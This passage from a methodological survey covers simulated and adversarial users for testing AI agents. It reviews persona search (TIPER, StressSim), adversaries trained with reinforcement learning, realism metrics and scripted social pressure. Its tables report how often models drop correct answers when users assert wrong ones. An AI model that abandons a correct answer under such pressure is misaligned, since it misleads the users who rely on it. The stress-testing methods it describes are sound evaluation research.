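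The charity task, the only one with the rationality term, gives the best evidence for the method. Success fell for all six systems. It fell most for MASP's own systems, which the user had trained against, though only by a few conversations out of 99. When the hard user did agree to donate, the agreement was more likely to be reasonable for five of the six systems. For the larger imitation-trained system, 79% of successes with the hard user met the rationality standard, compared with 62% with the soft user. The judge that measured this also supplied the training reward, which favours the hard user in this comparison, but people agreed with the judge on 91.8% of the turns they checked.

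The system also benefited. With the hard user in the charity task, MASP's larger system succeeded 78.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the planner and 57.6% for imitation alone. Cheng and colleagues had found the same kind of benefit in 2019 when they trained a bargaining agent in alternation with an RL adversary. The attack led the agent by 2.32 points before this training and trailed it by 1.80 afterward.

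### No comparison on equal budgets

None of the studies discussed here compares a user with trained weights to a hand-written persona on the same query budget. Huang and colleagues compare EMBER with fixed test cases, an untrained small model and a model trained on logs. Liu and colleagues compare two users with trained weights. StressSim and TIPER are compared with hand-written users, but they search for instructions and do not train any weights.

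The query budget could matter a great deal. In the backing-down task, EMBER's one-turn version tries 32 messages for each of 73 conversations and goes through the set three times, for a total of about 7,000 messages. The untrained model gets none of these practice queries. With the same budget, it could try 96 messages in each conversation and keep any that worked. If every message had a 2% chance of success, at least one would work in about 86% of the conversations. The real figure would probably be lower, because successes are likely to cluster in a few easy conversations. It would also count every conversation in which any of the 96 messages worked, whereas EMBER's 45% is the success rate of fresh messages from the trained adversary.

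A fairer test would give both teams the same model to play the user and 7,000 queries each. One team would use them for reinforcement learning, while the other could write 70 personas, try each 100 times and keep the best. The test would then compare the results on conversations that neither team had used before.

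## Whether simulated users behave like people

A simulated customer can keep a task valid and solvable but still be unrealistic, behaving as few real customers would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes two conversations about returning the same air purifier. When the agent asks for a name and zip code, the human participant types "Daiki Johnson 80273". He later answers "I am not sure" and takes eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, takes three. It writes in full sentences, repeats the order number and refund method when it confirms, and thanks the agent. Its messages don't break the task, but they make the agent's job easier.

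Real people also make mistakes that break the task. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) gives an airline conversation as an example of simulator error. The customer asks for four bags instead of the three in his instructions, gives the wrong reservation number, and then complains that the agent has opened the wrong reservation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the same lines to a human participant. By Kantharuban and Mueller's labels, the user was to blame for 21% of the failed conversations with real people. A test that counts only valid conversations therefore removes some human behaviour along with the simulator's mistakes. This is reasonable when the tester wants to know what the agent did wrong, but the remaining users make fewer mistakes than real people do.

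### Comparing 451 people with 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every conversation.

Their User-Sim Index (USI) runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four describe the conversation: communication style, how much information the user gives and how early, how the user asks for clarification, and how the user reacts when things go wrong. A program counts words and patterns for each trait and compares the simulator's figure $M$ with the human figure $H$:

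$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 47.6 for that trait. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates. It sorts the tasks into five groups by difficulty and averages the gaps between the rates with simulated and human users:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

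Here $S_b$ is the set of tasks in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of tasks. The grouping catches a simulator that is too easy on some tasks and too hard on others, even if its overall success rate looks right. The sixth score, Eval, measures how closely the simulator's answers to a satisfaction survey match people's. With $D_1$ to $D_4$ for the conversation scores,

$$\text{USI} = \frac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\bigr)$$

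People scored 92.7 when compared with other people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0 overall but only 45.1 on communication, where people scored 87.4. The models wrote too much and too politely. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The participants had no instructions to make the agent fail, so this is direct evidence that an ordinary person can be harder to serve than a cooperative simulator.

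τ-bench's own scores also differed from people's opinions. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successes. They may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can leave happy without noticing that the agent has exchanged the wrong item.

The index has two weaknesses as a measure of realism. It compares averages, so a simulator that is always moderately polite could match a mix of very polite and very curt people. The human conversations used as a reference are also cleaner than real customer traffic. The participants were playing a role, with none of their own money at stake, and a GPT-5 judge removed conversations in which they followed their instructions badly.

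### Prompting for human traits

One possible remedy is to describe these differences in the simulator's prompt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. They ran it on 50 tasks. The trait figures below are percentages, mostly of user messages. Front-loading is the share of the user's words that come in the first two messages.

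| Measure | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Front-loading | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Clarifying questions | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Uncertain | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Contains a dash | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Emotional | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Changes approach | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| ECE (lower is better) | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| USI | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

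The prompt brought politeness and front-loading closer to the human figures, but it raised uncertainty to twice the human rate. The model had matched people on emotion by default, but showed less emotion when the prompt asked for frustration. The agent's success rates with the simulated users also moved further from its rates with people. A test of one prompt on one model can't show that prompting never works, but it does show why anyone who writes a persona by hand should measure the resulting behaviour. An instruction such as "express uncertainty" doesn't specify how often real customers do so.

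### Models trained on real users' messages

Another approach is to train a model on real user turns to write the user's side of a conversation, as Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did with the user language models in *Flipping the Dialogue*. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and maths conversations with a prompted simulator as the user, and 57.4% with their trained model. The user model was trained to predict what users write, not to make GPT-4o fail.

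Some of the 17-point fall could still be due to errors by the user model. On τ-bench, Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter version, UserLM-8B, a USI of 62.0, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. UserLM-8B included nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. They attribute the agent's low success with UserLM-8B to the user model's weak instruction-following.

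Kantharuban and Mueller's results support this explanation. The agent succeeded in 22% of conversations with UserLM-8B and 61% with people, but UserLM-8B itself caused 75% of the failures in its conversations. When they excluded failures caused by the user or the test software, the agent succeeded in 70% of the remaining conversations with UserLM-8B and 75% with people. Most of the extra difficulty on these tasks came from UserLM-8B failing to stay in its role. Coding and maths conversations make different demands, so this does not overturn the original result, but the same audit would show how much of the 17-point difference is due to GPT-4o.

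### Evolving personas to resemble people

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduces Persona Policies, or PPol, which keeps a general-purpose model as the user and searches for better instructions to give it. The search is similar to those behind StressSim and TIPER, but it rewards behaving like people instead of failure.

The search revises a Python program that writes personas, starting with four behaviours: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. For each task, a language model proposes a varied group of customers by switching behaviours on or off, then expands each combination into instructions. The simulator uses each set of instructions in a conversation, and the search software reduces the user's messages to 19 numbers, such as words per turn and the rate of clarifying questions. Chopra and colleagues call this list a fingerprint.

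A classifier trained on human and default-simulator conversations estimates the probability that each fingerprint is human. This alone could reward ten copies of one convincing customer, so the search also measures coverage. Let $F$ be the fingerprints of the simulated users and $H$ those of real people. The error is

$$e = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\min_{f \in F}\lVert h - f\rVert \;+\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\min_{h \in H}\lVert f - h\rVert$$

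The left-hand sum is large when some people have no simulated user like them, and the right-hand sum is large when some simulated users resemble no real person. Coverage is 1 when $e$ is zero and falls to 0 when $e$ reaches twice the average distance between two real people. The search maximises a weighted average of human-likeness and coverage. A language model reads the best and worst conversations and suggests what made them look human or artificial, and another model edits the program.

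The evolved programs raised the combined score by 0.33 to 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1, in retail and airline tasks. The classifier's output is weak evidence on its own, because the search optimized for it. Chopra and colleagues therefore asked people to judge conversations without knowing their source. The annotators rated PPol's users as human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the default simulator's and close to the rate for real people.

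### Training a user against a discriminator

DIAL, the method that Zhu and colleagues used for their mental health chatbot, changes the user model's weights. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on up to 160,000 real sessions. They then trained a discriminator to estimate, after each user message, the probability $p_t$ that the session was real. A message's reward is the change in the log-odds:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1 - p_{t-1}}$$

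Suppose the discriminator gives a session a 60% chance of being real, and the simulated user then writes "Thank you, that is so insightful." If the probability drops to 30%, the message gets a reward of −1.25. A message such as "idk maybe" that raised the probability to 70% would get a reward of 0.44.

DIAL finds the two lowest-scoring messages in a session and samples eight alternatives for each. It pairs each message with its best alternative and keeps the pair only if the original has a negative reward and the alternative a positive one. Training then makes the better message more likely relative to the worse one. Zhu and colleagues repeated this three times, with a new discriminator each time, because a simulator that keeps training against an old discriminator can learn to exploit that discriminator's weaknesses.

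Judges from the team saw a real and a simulated session side by side and tried to pick the real one. They were right 67% of the time before this training and 55% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. With 100 pairs per simulator, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points. A newly trained discriminator could still find differences, although by the tenth turn the correlation between its verdicts and the truth had fallen from 0.80 to 0.34.

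More usefully for testing, Zhu and colleagues checked whether the simulator revealed the same problems as real users. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between problem rates with simulated and real users rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after two rounds and was 0.78 after three. With only 14 versions, the 95% interval for the 0.82 correlation is roughly 0.5 to 0.94. The mix of problems matched that of real users most closely after the third round. Models prompted to play users produced too few problems because they were unrealistically compliant. DIAL needs a large collection of real conversations, which a company testing a new service will not have.

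### The same score from a different failure

Matching how often an agent fails is easier than matching why it fails. Kantharuban and Mueller tested both with a method called calibrated user embeddings (CUE). An encoder condenses a recorded conversation into a vector, and a decoder turns the vector into written instructions about how the user behaves. Any language model can then play the user when prompted with these instructions and examples from similar training conversations. CUE is trained on differences between what people wrote and what four simulators wrote in their place, without information about whether an agent succeeded.

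The experiment replayed 483 human conversations from the Sim2Real study, with CUE given each person's own transcript to imitate. New PPol programs were also evolved for comparison. In the table, the detection score is 0 when a judge model can't tell simulated from human users and 0.5 when it can tell every time.

| User | Model playing the user | Detection score | Agent's success (%) | Failures blamed on the user (%) |
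|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 61 | 21 |
| Default | GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.44 | 70 | 29 |
| PPol | GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.09 | 39 | 53 |
| CUE | GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.18 | 70 | 31 |
| Default | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.38 | 40 | 9 |
| PPol | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.17 | 27 | 88 |
| CUE | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.14 | 73 | 16 |

With GPT 5.4 Mini, PPol's users were the hardest to distinguish from people, but the agent did far worse with them than with people. The default user was easy to spot, yet its success rate and share of blame were close to the human figures. A simulated user can therefore sound human without testing an agent as a human would, or vice versa. Kantharuban and Mueller compare their own method with others that they adapted, so the exact ranking deserves some caution.

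A matching success rate can also be misleading. RealUserSim, which writes profiles from real chat logs, came within 5 points of the human success rate when GPT 5.4 Mini played users drawn from those profiles. In 100 conversations, people would produce about 39 failures, 8 of them caused by the user. RealUserSim would produce about 44, 26 of them caused by the user. The agent or the test software would therefore cause about 31 failures with people but only 18 with the simulator. A developer who looked only at the success rates would wrongly think the simulator had reproduced the agent's weaknesses.

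Even when the agent was at fault in both the original conversation and the replay, it often made different mistakes. For example, it might send the original customer the wrong item but leave the simulated one stuck at the identity check. Kantharuban and Mueller measured how well the kinds of mistake matched using macro-F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and gives rare mistakes the same weight as common ones. The best simulator, CUE with GPT 5.4 Mini, scored 0.24, based on 70 pairs of failures. A perfect score is unrealistic because two people attempting the same task might also run into different mistakes, but 0.24 is too low for a developer to rely on a replay to show what happened to a particular customer.

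Another of their measures uses tasks on which two people had different outcomes. CUE's replays of those two people also had different outcomes in 27% or 28% of cases, depending on the model. With the default user, which knows nothing about either person, outcomes differed in 30% to 34% of cases. By this measure, CUE reproduces the effect of individual users no better than random variation does.

### Checking the checks

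Realism scores can miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, damaged a simulator in ten ways and tested whether existing measures gave it lower scores. They used real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with an agent. The damaged simulators might pursue a different goal, stop early, approve broken work or favour one agent over the others.

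Three published sets of measures detected six, five and six of the ten faults. None of them detected the favouritism, which would directly distort a comparison between agents. When every user had been told to approve broken work, the best measure in one set almost always scored the damaged users higher than the undamaged ones.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose checking a simulator at three levels:

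- *Agent rankings.* The simulated users' reactions should put agents in the same order as an independent reference, such as the reactions of real users.
- *The population.* Simulated users as a group should resemble real ones in what they do, how they write, how they respond to the agent's errors and how much of the information they supply.
- *Each conversation.* The simulated user should keep the goal, requirements, style and standards of the person it represents.

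A simulated user can keep a real user's goal and still behave differently. In one of their examples, a real user who wanted a gaming overlay complained that it was "just like not updating". The simulated user wanted the same overlay, but did the agent's debugging by telling it which function calls to fix in which file.

The new measures detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same team chose the faults and the measures, and counted a fault as detected if any one measure dropped reliably. The population measures missed early stopping because the undamaged simulator talked for longer than real people, so cutting its conversations short made them look more human.

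Zhou, Hsu and colleagues scored six simulators, and none came first at every level. The simulator that ranked agents best had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the reference, meaning it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents (nine agents in all) in the right order. The simulator that best resembled the real population had a correlation of 0.44, or 26 pairs. The difference of four pairs is small, but it doesn't suggest that the more realistic population ranks agents better.

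### How often such users occur

TIPER's search rewards personas that make the agent fail, so it could easily have found customers unlike any human. Xie and colleagues found that in two domains, its personas scored closer to human references than the default user did, but below human users. This suggests that the search did not make its users less humanlike than the one it started from. It does not show that a real customer would lead the agent into the same mistakes. PPol's users sounded human but reproduced human outcomes poorly.

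The human-likeness score also doesn't measure how common customers like TIPER's persona are. In telecom, GPT-5.4 scored 81.5% with the default user and 56.2% with the persona. If 5% of customers behaved like the persona and the rest like the default user, the average would be 80.2%. If half did, it would be 68.9%. The human-likeness score could be the same in both cases, because it compares behaviour without counting the people who show it.

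PPol's coverage measure has the same limitation, even though it is meant to represent the whole range of users. Suppose 90 of 100 real customers are terse and 10 are chatty. Five terse and five chatty personas could achieve full coverage, because every customer would have a close match among the personas, and every persona would have one among the customers. If the agent succeeds with 80% of terse customers and 40% of chatty ones, its real success rate is 76%, but a test with the ten personas would give 60%. To correct the figure, a tester would have to count terse and chatty customers in a representative sample of real conversations.

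## Which failures each kind of adversary reveals

Counting terse and chatty customers shows how much each group affects an agent's overall score, but it doesn't explain why the agent fails with the chatty ones. These customers may mention a request too late, change their minds or distract the agent, and each problem needs a different fix. A tester can change one named behaviour in a hand-written persona and keep everything else the same. An adversary found by search or training usually combines several behaviours, so the tester has to work out afterwards which ones caused the failure.

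### Five ways to assert the same wrong answer

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, scripted social pressure one sentence at a time. They asked five multimodal models, which read images as well as text, about clock faces, pathology images, maths diagrams and photographs used to test for racial stereotypes. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly by itself. The user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways. The wrong answer to each question stayed the same, so only the words around it changed.

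In one setting, the assertion came with the question; in the other, it came after the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often the model moved to the wrong answer, averaged over the five models.

| What the user says | With the question (%) | After the model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is X | 57.9 | 51.7 |
| As an expert, I can confirm it is X | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| Everyone I have consulted agrees it is X | 39.8 | 41.3 |
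| I believe it is X | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| I am absolutely convinced it is X | 24.0 | 23.8 |

The bare statement did the most damage in both settings, more than twice as much as the claim to be absolutely convinced. Making a scripted user sound more forceful may therefore make it less effective.

Claimed expertise changed more answers than claimed consensus when the pressure came with the question, but fewer when it came after the model's answer. Both differences are statistically significant. Islam and colleagues call the later pressure "repeated", but the user pushes only once, so the result does not show the effect of persistence.

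The reversal also doesn't hold in every model. Expertise led in both settings for GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and consensus led in both for Mistral Small 4. The order changed clearly only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also changed for Grok 4.2, but expertise started only 0.3 points ahead, and some of Grok's later replies are missing from the data.

An effect attributed to a kind of pressure may also come from the particular sentence used to express it. Islam and colleagues checked this by writing three more versions of each sentence and testing them on a smaller set of questions. Rates ranged from 36.4% to 52.1% for the four expert sentences and from 25.5% to 43.1% for the four consensus sentences. The expert sentences had a stronger effect on average, but the weakest of them had less effect than the strongest consensus sentence. They checked only pressure sent with the question. The result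 in the other setting is based on one sentence of each kind, so the reversal may not hold with different wording.

### Eight challenges in random order

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) used a longer script. They gave 700 multiple-choice questions to nine reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Whenever a model answered correctly, the user made eight challenges in random order, regardless of the model's replies.

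Suggesting a specific wrong answer produced the highest or second-highest rate of changed answers in every model. An appeal to expertise was the least effective challenge overall, which seems to contradict the table above. But the expert in this script only says that the reply is inaccurate, while the expert in the other study also supplies a wrong answer. This is a likely explanation for the different results, but the models and questions differ too. A tester could check it by adding a wrong answer to the expert's message and changing nothing else.

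Models changed their answer in 1,108 conversations. Li and colleagues sort these into four types of failure, which they define by the challenge that came before the change:

| Type of failure | Challenges that define it | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | "Are you sure?"; simple disagreement | 338 |
| Social conformity | Expertise; majority opinion; false agreement | 337 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Hurt feelings; rudeness | 278 |
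| Suggestion hijacking | A suggested wrong answer | 155 |

A fifth type, reasoning fatigue, covers 239 conversations. For each model, the reasoning fatigue count equals the number of conversations in which the answer changed back and forth at least three times. These conversations also appear under one of the other four types, so the published total of 1,347 failures includes them twice.

Li and colleagues report that self-doubt and social conformity account for half of all failures. But these two types cover five of the eight challenges, so they would account for 62.5% of the conversations in the table if every challenge were equally effective. They account for 61%. Their large share therefore reflects how many challenges each type includes more than how models reason.

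The counts are more informative for individual models. Grok-4.1 changed its answer in 92 conversations, and 44 of those changes (48%) came after the challenge that suggested a wrong answer. If all eight challenges were equally effective, each would account for 12.5%. A developer could act on this result because it identifies both the model and the message it is vulnerable to.

The fixed script also shows how long a failure lasts. In 566 of the 1,108 conversations, the model stayed wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to the right answer. A test that stopped at the first wrong answer would not distinguish these conversations from those in which the model never recovered.

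### Interpreting what TIPER found

TIPER's personas lowered scores in every domain that Xie and colleagues tested, but the scores don't show which part of a persona caused the drop. To investigate, Xie and colleagues collected 139 pairs of conversations with GPT-5.4 from eight customer-service and everyday-service domains. In each pair, the agent succeeded with the default user but failed at the same task with a TIPER persona, even though the user made no task-critical error.

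Two judge models labelled the user's behaviour and the agent's mistake in separate passes. The analysis includes only the labels both judges agreed on. The table shows which mistakes appeared most often with each behaviour.

| User's behaviour | Agent's mistake |
|---|---|
| *Incremental requests:* reveals part of the task after the agent has started on the rest | Takes the first workable option without checking the others, or wrongly assumes it lacks a tool |
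| *Sparse information:* leaves out identifying details | Trusts the user's account without checking it |
| *Uncorrected assumptions:* lets the agent's wrong guess stand | Trusts the user's account without checking it |
| *Bundled actions:* asks for several things at once | No single mistake stands out |

Xie and colleagues attribute these mistakes to three broader weaknesses. The agent loses track of requirements as they change, accepts claims without checking them even when it could, and commits to an action too early.

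In the customer-service domains, sparse information made up 28.1% of the labels in their chart and incremental requests 21.9%. In the everyday-service domains, incremental requests made up 54.9% and bundled actions 24.6%. The chart includes only six of the ten behaviours in the scheme, and one conversation can have several labels, so these percentages are not shares of conversations.

Xie and colleagues describe the links as associations, which is appropriate given how they chose the pairs. Suppose a persona has no effect, and the agent succeeds 70% of the time with either user. If each user tries every task once, the agent will succeed with the default user and fail with the persona on 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of tasks. Each of those pairs would look like a failure caused by the persona.

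The analysis also leaves out conversations in which the agent succeeded with TIPER's persona. A persona that has the user reveal requests one at a time will produce incremental requests in most conversations, whether the agent succeeds or fails. If incremental requests appear in 90% of failures and 90% of successes, we can't learn from them why the agent failed. To estimate a behaviour's effect, a tester needs the failure rate with and without it.

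Some links between user behaviour and agent mistakes are partly built into the definitions. One type of mistake is accepting a user's imprecise description of a device, and another is wrongly deciding that a user's options conflict after the user reveals them piecemeal. The judges label the behaviour and the mistake separately, but a definition that mentions both makes them more likely to appear together. Dropping the cases on which the judges disagreed may also favour failures that are easy to classify.

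The model that writes a persona can also be wrong about why the persona works. The retail persona who thinks in "tiny service tickets" was supposed to make the agent act before it had heard every request. In the published conversation, the agent heard every request and then refused to carry out two compatible changes. The persona may still have contributed to that failure.

### Tactics that recur in StressSim

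Sharma and colleagues classified the searched instructions by tactic. A language model extracted the tactics from each set of instructions, a clustering program grouped similar tactics, and a language model named the groups. The table shows what share of the instructions used each tactic.

| Tactic | MultiWOZ (%) | τ-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a detail or goal only at a later stage | 48 | 34 |
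| Refer back to earlier messages instead of repeating a detail | 50 | 0 |
| Ask for an option by rank or comparison | 36 | 0 |
| Test whether the agent confuses identifiers, or availability with a completed action | 24 | 8 |
| Combine several items or actions | 0 | 18 |
| Change or withhold consent near confirmation | 6 | 14 |
| Use an order of actions that blocks a later one | 0 | 8 |
| Send fragments or noisy wording | 10 | 0 |

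Staged disclosure, in the top row, is the only tactic common in both sets of tasks. It closely resembles TIPER's incremental requests, so two different searches found much the same behaviour. None of Shim and colleagues' four hand-written behaviours is built around it, but an author could write a persona that is, so a search can suggest behaviours for later hand-written tests.

The agreement between the two searches is weaker evidence than it appears because a language model proposes the changes in both. Language models may simply favour revealing information later, which Sharma and colleagues give as an example of a revision the search might make. The table also counts instructions, not failures, and doesn't show how much harm a tactic does by itself. A tactic might survive only because it appears alongside a more damaging one.

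### When a search keeps finding the same failure

An adversary that is rewarded for each failure has no reason to look for different kinds. Suppose late requests make an agent fail 60% of the time, and false claims make it fail 40% of the time. If the adversary uses late requests in a share $q$ of conversations and false claims in the rest, its success rate is

$$R(q) = 0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

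The adversary's score is highest when $q$ is 1, so the best-scoring adversary never makes a false claim. If the developer then fixes the failures caused by late requests, the same adversary will find no failures, although false claims still cause 40% of conversations to fail.

One remedy is to add a bonus for variety. A common choice is entropy, which is 0 when the adversary uses a single tactic and highest when it uses all of them equally:

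$$R(q) + \lambda H(q), \qquad H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best mixture uses late requests 73% of the time, and the success rate falls from 60% to about 55%. The adversary now covers both weaknesses, but its average success rate is no longer that of the most damaging single tactic.

The bonus only helps if it measures the right kind of variety, such as different ploys or different agent mistakes rather than different wording. An adversary trained with EMBER's penalty for repeated wording could still use the same ploy in every conversation. TIPER's check for near-copies compares the text of personas, but two differently worded personas could still lead the agent into the same mistake. In research on automated attacks, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also measures the variety of prompts, alongside their success rate, and favours new personas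 when scores tie.

Another remedy is an archive, which keeps several successful adversaries instead of only the best. TIPER's active set of up to three personas is a small archive, but some of the differences between its personas may be due to chance. Suppose two personas have the same effect and make the agent fail half the time on each of 30 ranking tasks. With two conversations per task, the chance that either persona dominates the other is about 1 in 38,000, so the program would almost always treat them as complementary.

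TIPER trims the set by keeping the personas with the lowest average scores, which also favours strength over variety. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure does not guarantee diversity. Testing all three personas on the 40 delivery tasks would take 360 conversations, compared with 120 for the one they chose.

An archive could instead have a place for each type of failure and keep the strongest valid adversary in each. This addresses the problem more directly, but a judge has to classify every failure, and rare types may need many more conversations. TIPER names six types of mistake. A separate search for each, as long as TIPER's own searches in the everyday-service domains, would take roughly 2,600 to 3,200 conversations and at least 39 hours per domain. A shared search would take fewer conversations and less time, because any conversation could fill any place in the archive.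 The archive also needs a place for failures that fit no existing type. Otherwise it will discard them, even though finding such failures was the reason to use a search.

### One failure at 90% or five at 30%

Suppose a searched adversary makes a shop's agent fail in 90% of conversations, always by getting it to lose a late request. Five hand-written personas each make the same agent fail in 30% of conversations, and each exposes a different type of failure, one of which is losing late requests.

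The persona set is better for ranking this agent against another. Imagine a second agent that never loses late requests but fails 60% of the time with each of the other four personas. It never fails against the searched adversary, so it looks far better than the original agent on that test. With the persona set, it fails 48% of the time, compared with 30% for the original. Running a new search against the second agent would be fairer to the original, but the ranking would then compare each agent's worst discovered weakness, which might differ between them.

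The persona set gives the developer a more complete list of problems to fix. If the developer fixes the failure with late requests, the searched adversary's success rate drops from 90% to 0%, which makes the agent look fully repaired. The persona set's rate drops only from 30% to 24%, because the other four problems remain.

The searched adversary is better for checking that particular repair because it requires fewer conversations. Suppose a change to the agent halves the failure rate. At 5% significance and 80% power, a tester would need about 16 conversations before the change and 16 after to detect a fall from 90% to 45% with the searched adversary, but about 120 before and 120 after to detect a fall from 30% to 15% with the late-request persona. After any successful repair, the tester should run a new search, since the agent may have learned to handle only the old adversary's way of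 making late requests.

Neither rate is an estimate of risk. For $K$ kinds of customer who don't overlap, the expected loss per conversation is

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\, r_k\, c_k$$

where $f_k$ is the share of customers of kind $k$, $r_k$ is the agent's failure rate with them and $c_k$ is the average cost of a failure. Suppose one customer in 1,000 behaves like the searched adversary, while each persona describes 4% of customers. The adversary's kind of customer then accounts for failures in 0.09% of all conversations, and the five personas for failures in 6%.

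The costs can change the result. If the adversary's failure costs \$200 and the others cost \$1 each, the expected loss per conversation is 18 cents from the adversary's failure and 6 cents from the others. The persona set is usually the better starting point for estimating risk, because a tester can count its named behaviours in real conversations. But ignoring a rare, expensive failure would be a mistake.

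### Removing one behaviour at a time

A failure found by search is more useful once a tester knows which user behaviour caused it. In the retail example, TIPER's customer mentions her new address late and also asks the agent to wait before submitting the laptop change. Either behaviour could have caused the agent's refusal to make both changes.

The tester should first check whether the failure was due to chance. By the point of approval, the agent had listed the same changes for this customer as for the default user, but it completed only the default user's requests. The tester can restore each conversation to that point and let the agent continue 50 times. If it refuses equally often in both, nothing earlier in the conversation explains the failure.

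If the refusals are more common after TIPER's conversation, the tester can remove the persona's behaviours one at a time. In one version, the customer mentions the address at the start but still asks the agent to wait. In another, she mentions it late but doesn't ask the agent to wait. The goal, the facts, the shop's database and the model playing the customer stay the same.

Removing behaviours one at a time can mislead the tester when two of them interact. The tester therefore also needs a version with neither behaviour, as the invented failure rates below illustrate.

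| Customer's behaviour | Both needed (%) | Either enough (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 | 15 |
| Late address only | 20 | 58 |
| Request to wait only | 18 | 56 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |

In the "both needed" column, removing either behaviour almost eliminates the extra failures. In the "either enough" column, removing one behaviour changes very little, and a tester who stopped there might conclude that neither matters. The interaction is

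$$I = r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{late}} - r_{\text{wait}} + r_{\text{neither}}$$

which is 37 points in the "both needed" column and −39 in the other. If the two effects simply added up, it would be 0.

Published results can show the same kind of interaction. In Shim and colleagues' tests on τ-bench, impatient customers barely affected GPT-4.1-mini unless they also went off topic, an interaction of 5.3 points.

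These tests need more conversations than finding the failure did. To distinguish a 60% failure rate from a 40% one by the same standard as before, a tester needs about 97 conversations per version, or nearly 400 for all four. Detecting a small interaction would take many more, because an interaction is harder to measure than a difference between two versions. The tester should also read the conversations to confirm that the simulator followed each version, since a customer told to mention the address early may still mention it late. Once a behaviour appears to matter, the tester can try other wordings and new tasks to see whether the result applies beyond one customer with a laptop.

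A tester can also keep the user's message fixed and change something on the model's side. Islam and colleagues did this with three models, using questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They kept the image and the user's message, replaced the model's reasoning with its own earlier, correct reasoning, and asked only for a final answer. This recovered 79.2% of the wrong answers on the maths questions. The restored reasoning may have stated the right answer, which the model could have copied. But the same change recovered only 31.4% of the wrong answers about pathology images, so most of those answers stayed wrong even when the model was given its correct reasoning.

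## How an evaluation can justify its adversary

A shop might test its returns agent to learn how often it fails ordinary customers, whether it can serve honest customers who are hard to deal with, or whether a fraudster could talk it into a refund. A simulated user that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another. For example, the tester can't learn about fraud by simulating an impatient but honest customer, or estimate how many returns will go wrong on a normal day by simulating a fraudster who has practised on the agent 1,000 times. The tester should therefore write down the claim that the test has to support and use it to choose which users to simulate.

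### From the claim to the adversary class

For the shop, the three claims lead to quite different users:

| | Ordinary reliability | Reliability with difficult sincere users | Resistance to a determined opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What real customers ask for, in the same proportions | Anything the policy allows | Something the policy forbids |
| Knowledge of the agent | What customers know | What customers know | The policy and how the agent works |
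| Feedback | The agent's replies | The agent's replies | The agent's replies, and whether earlier attempts worked |
| Turns | As many as customers usually take | Up to the service's limit | Up to the limit, in repeated conversations |
| Query budget | None | Enough that more searching finds little | At least what a real opponent could afford |
| Limits on behaviour | Match real customers | Keep the goal and facts, and leave the task solvable | Anything a customer could type |
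| Score | Average | Worst found | Worst found, allowing for repeated attempts |

Measuring the agent's reliability in ordinary use requires a population of test users that resembles the shop's customers. Searching for failures would distort that population because it deliberately over-represents the customers whom the agent handles badly.

The query budget for sincere customers belongs to the tester, and Mei does not rehearse her return. A shop with a million customers will eventually meet one who mentions her new address at the worst possible moment, and the tester uses the budget to search for her in advance. Mei can have unlucky habits but no inside information, so she would no longer belong to the class if her instructions told her to exploit a known bug in the exchange tool.

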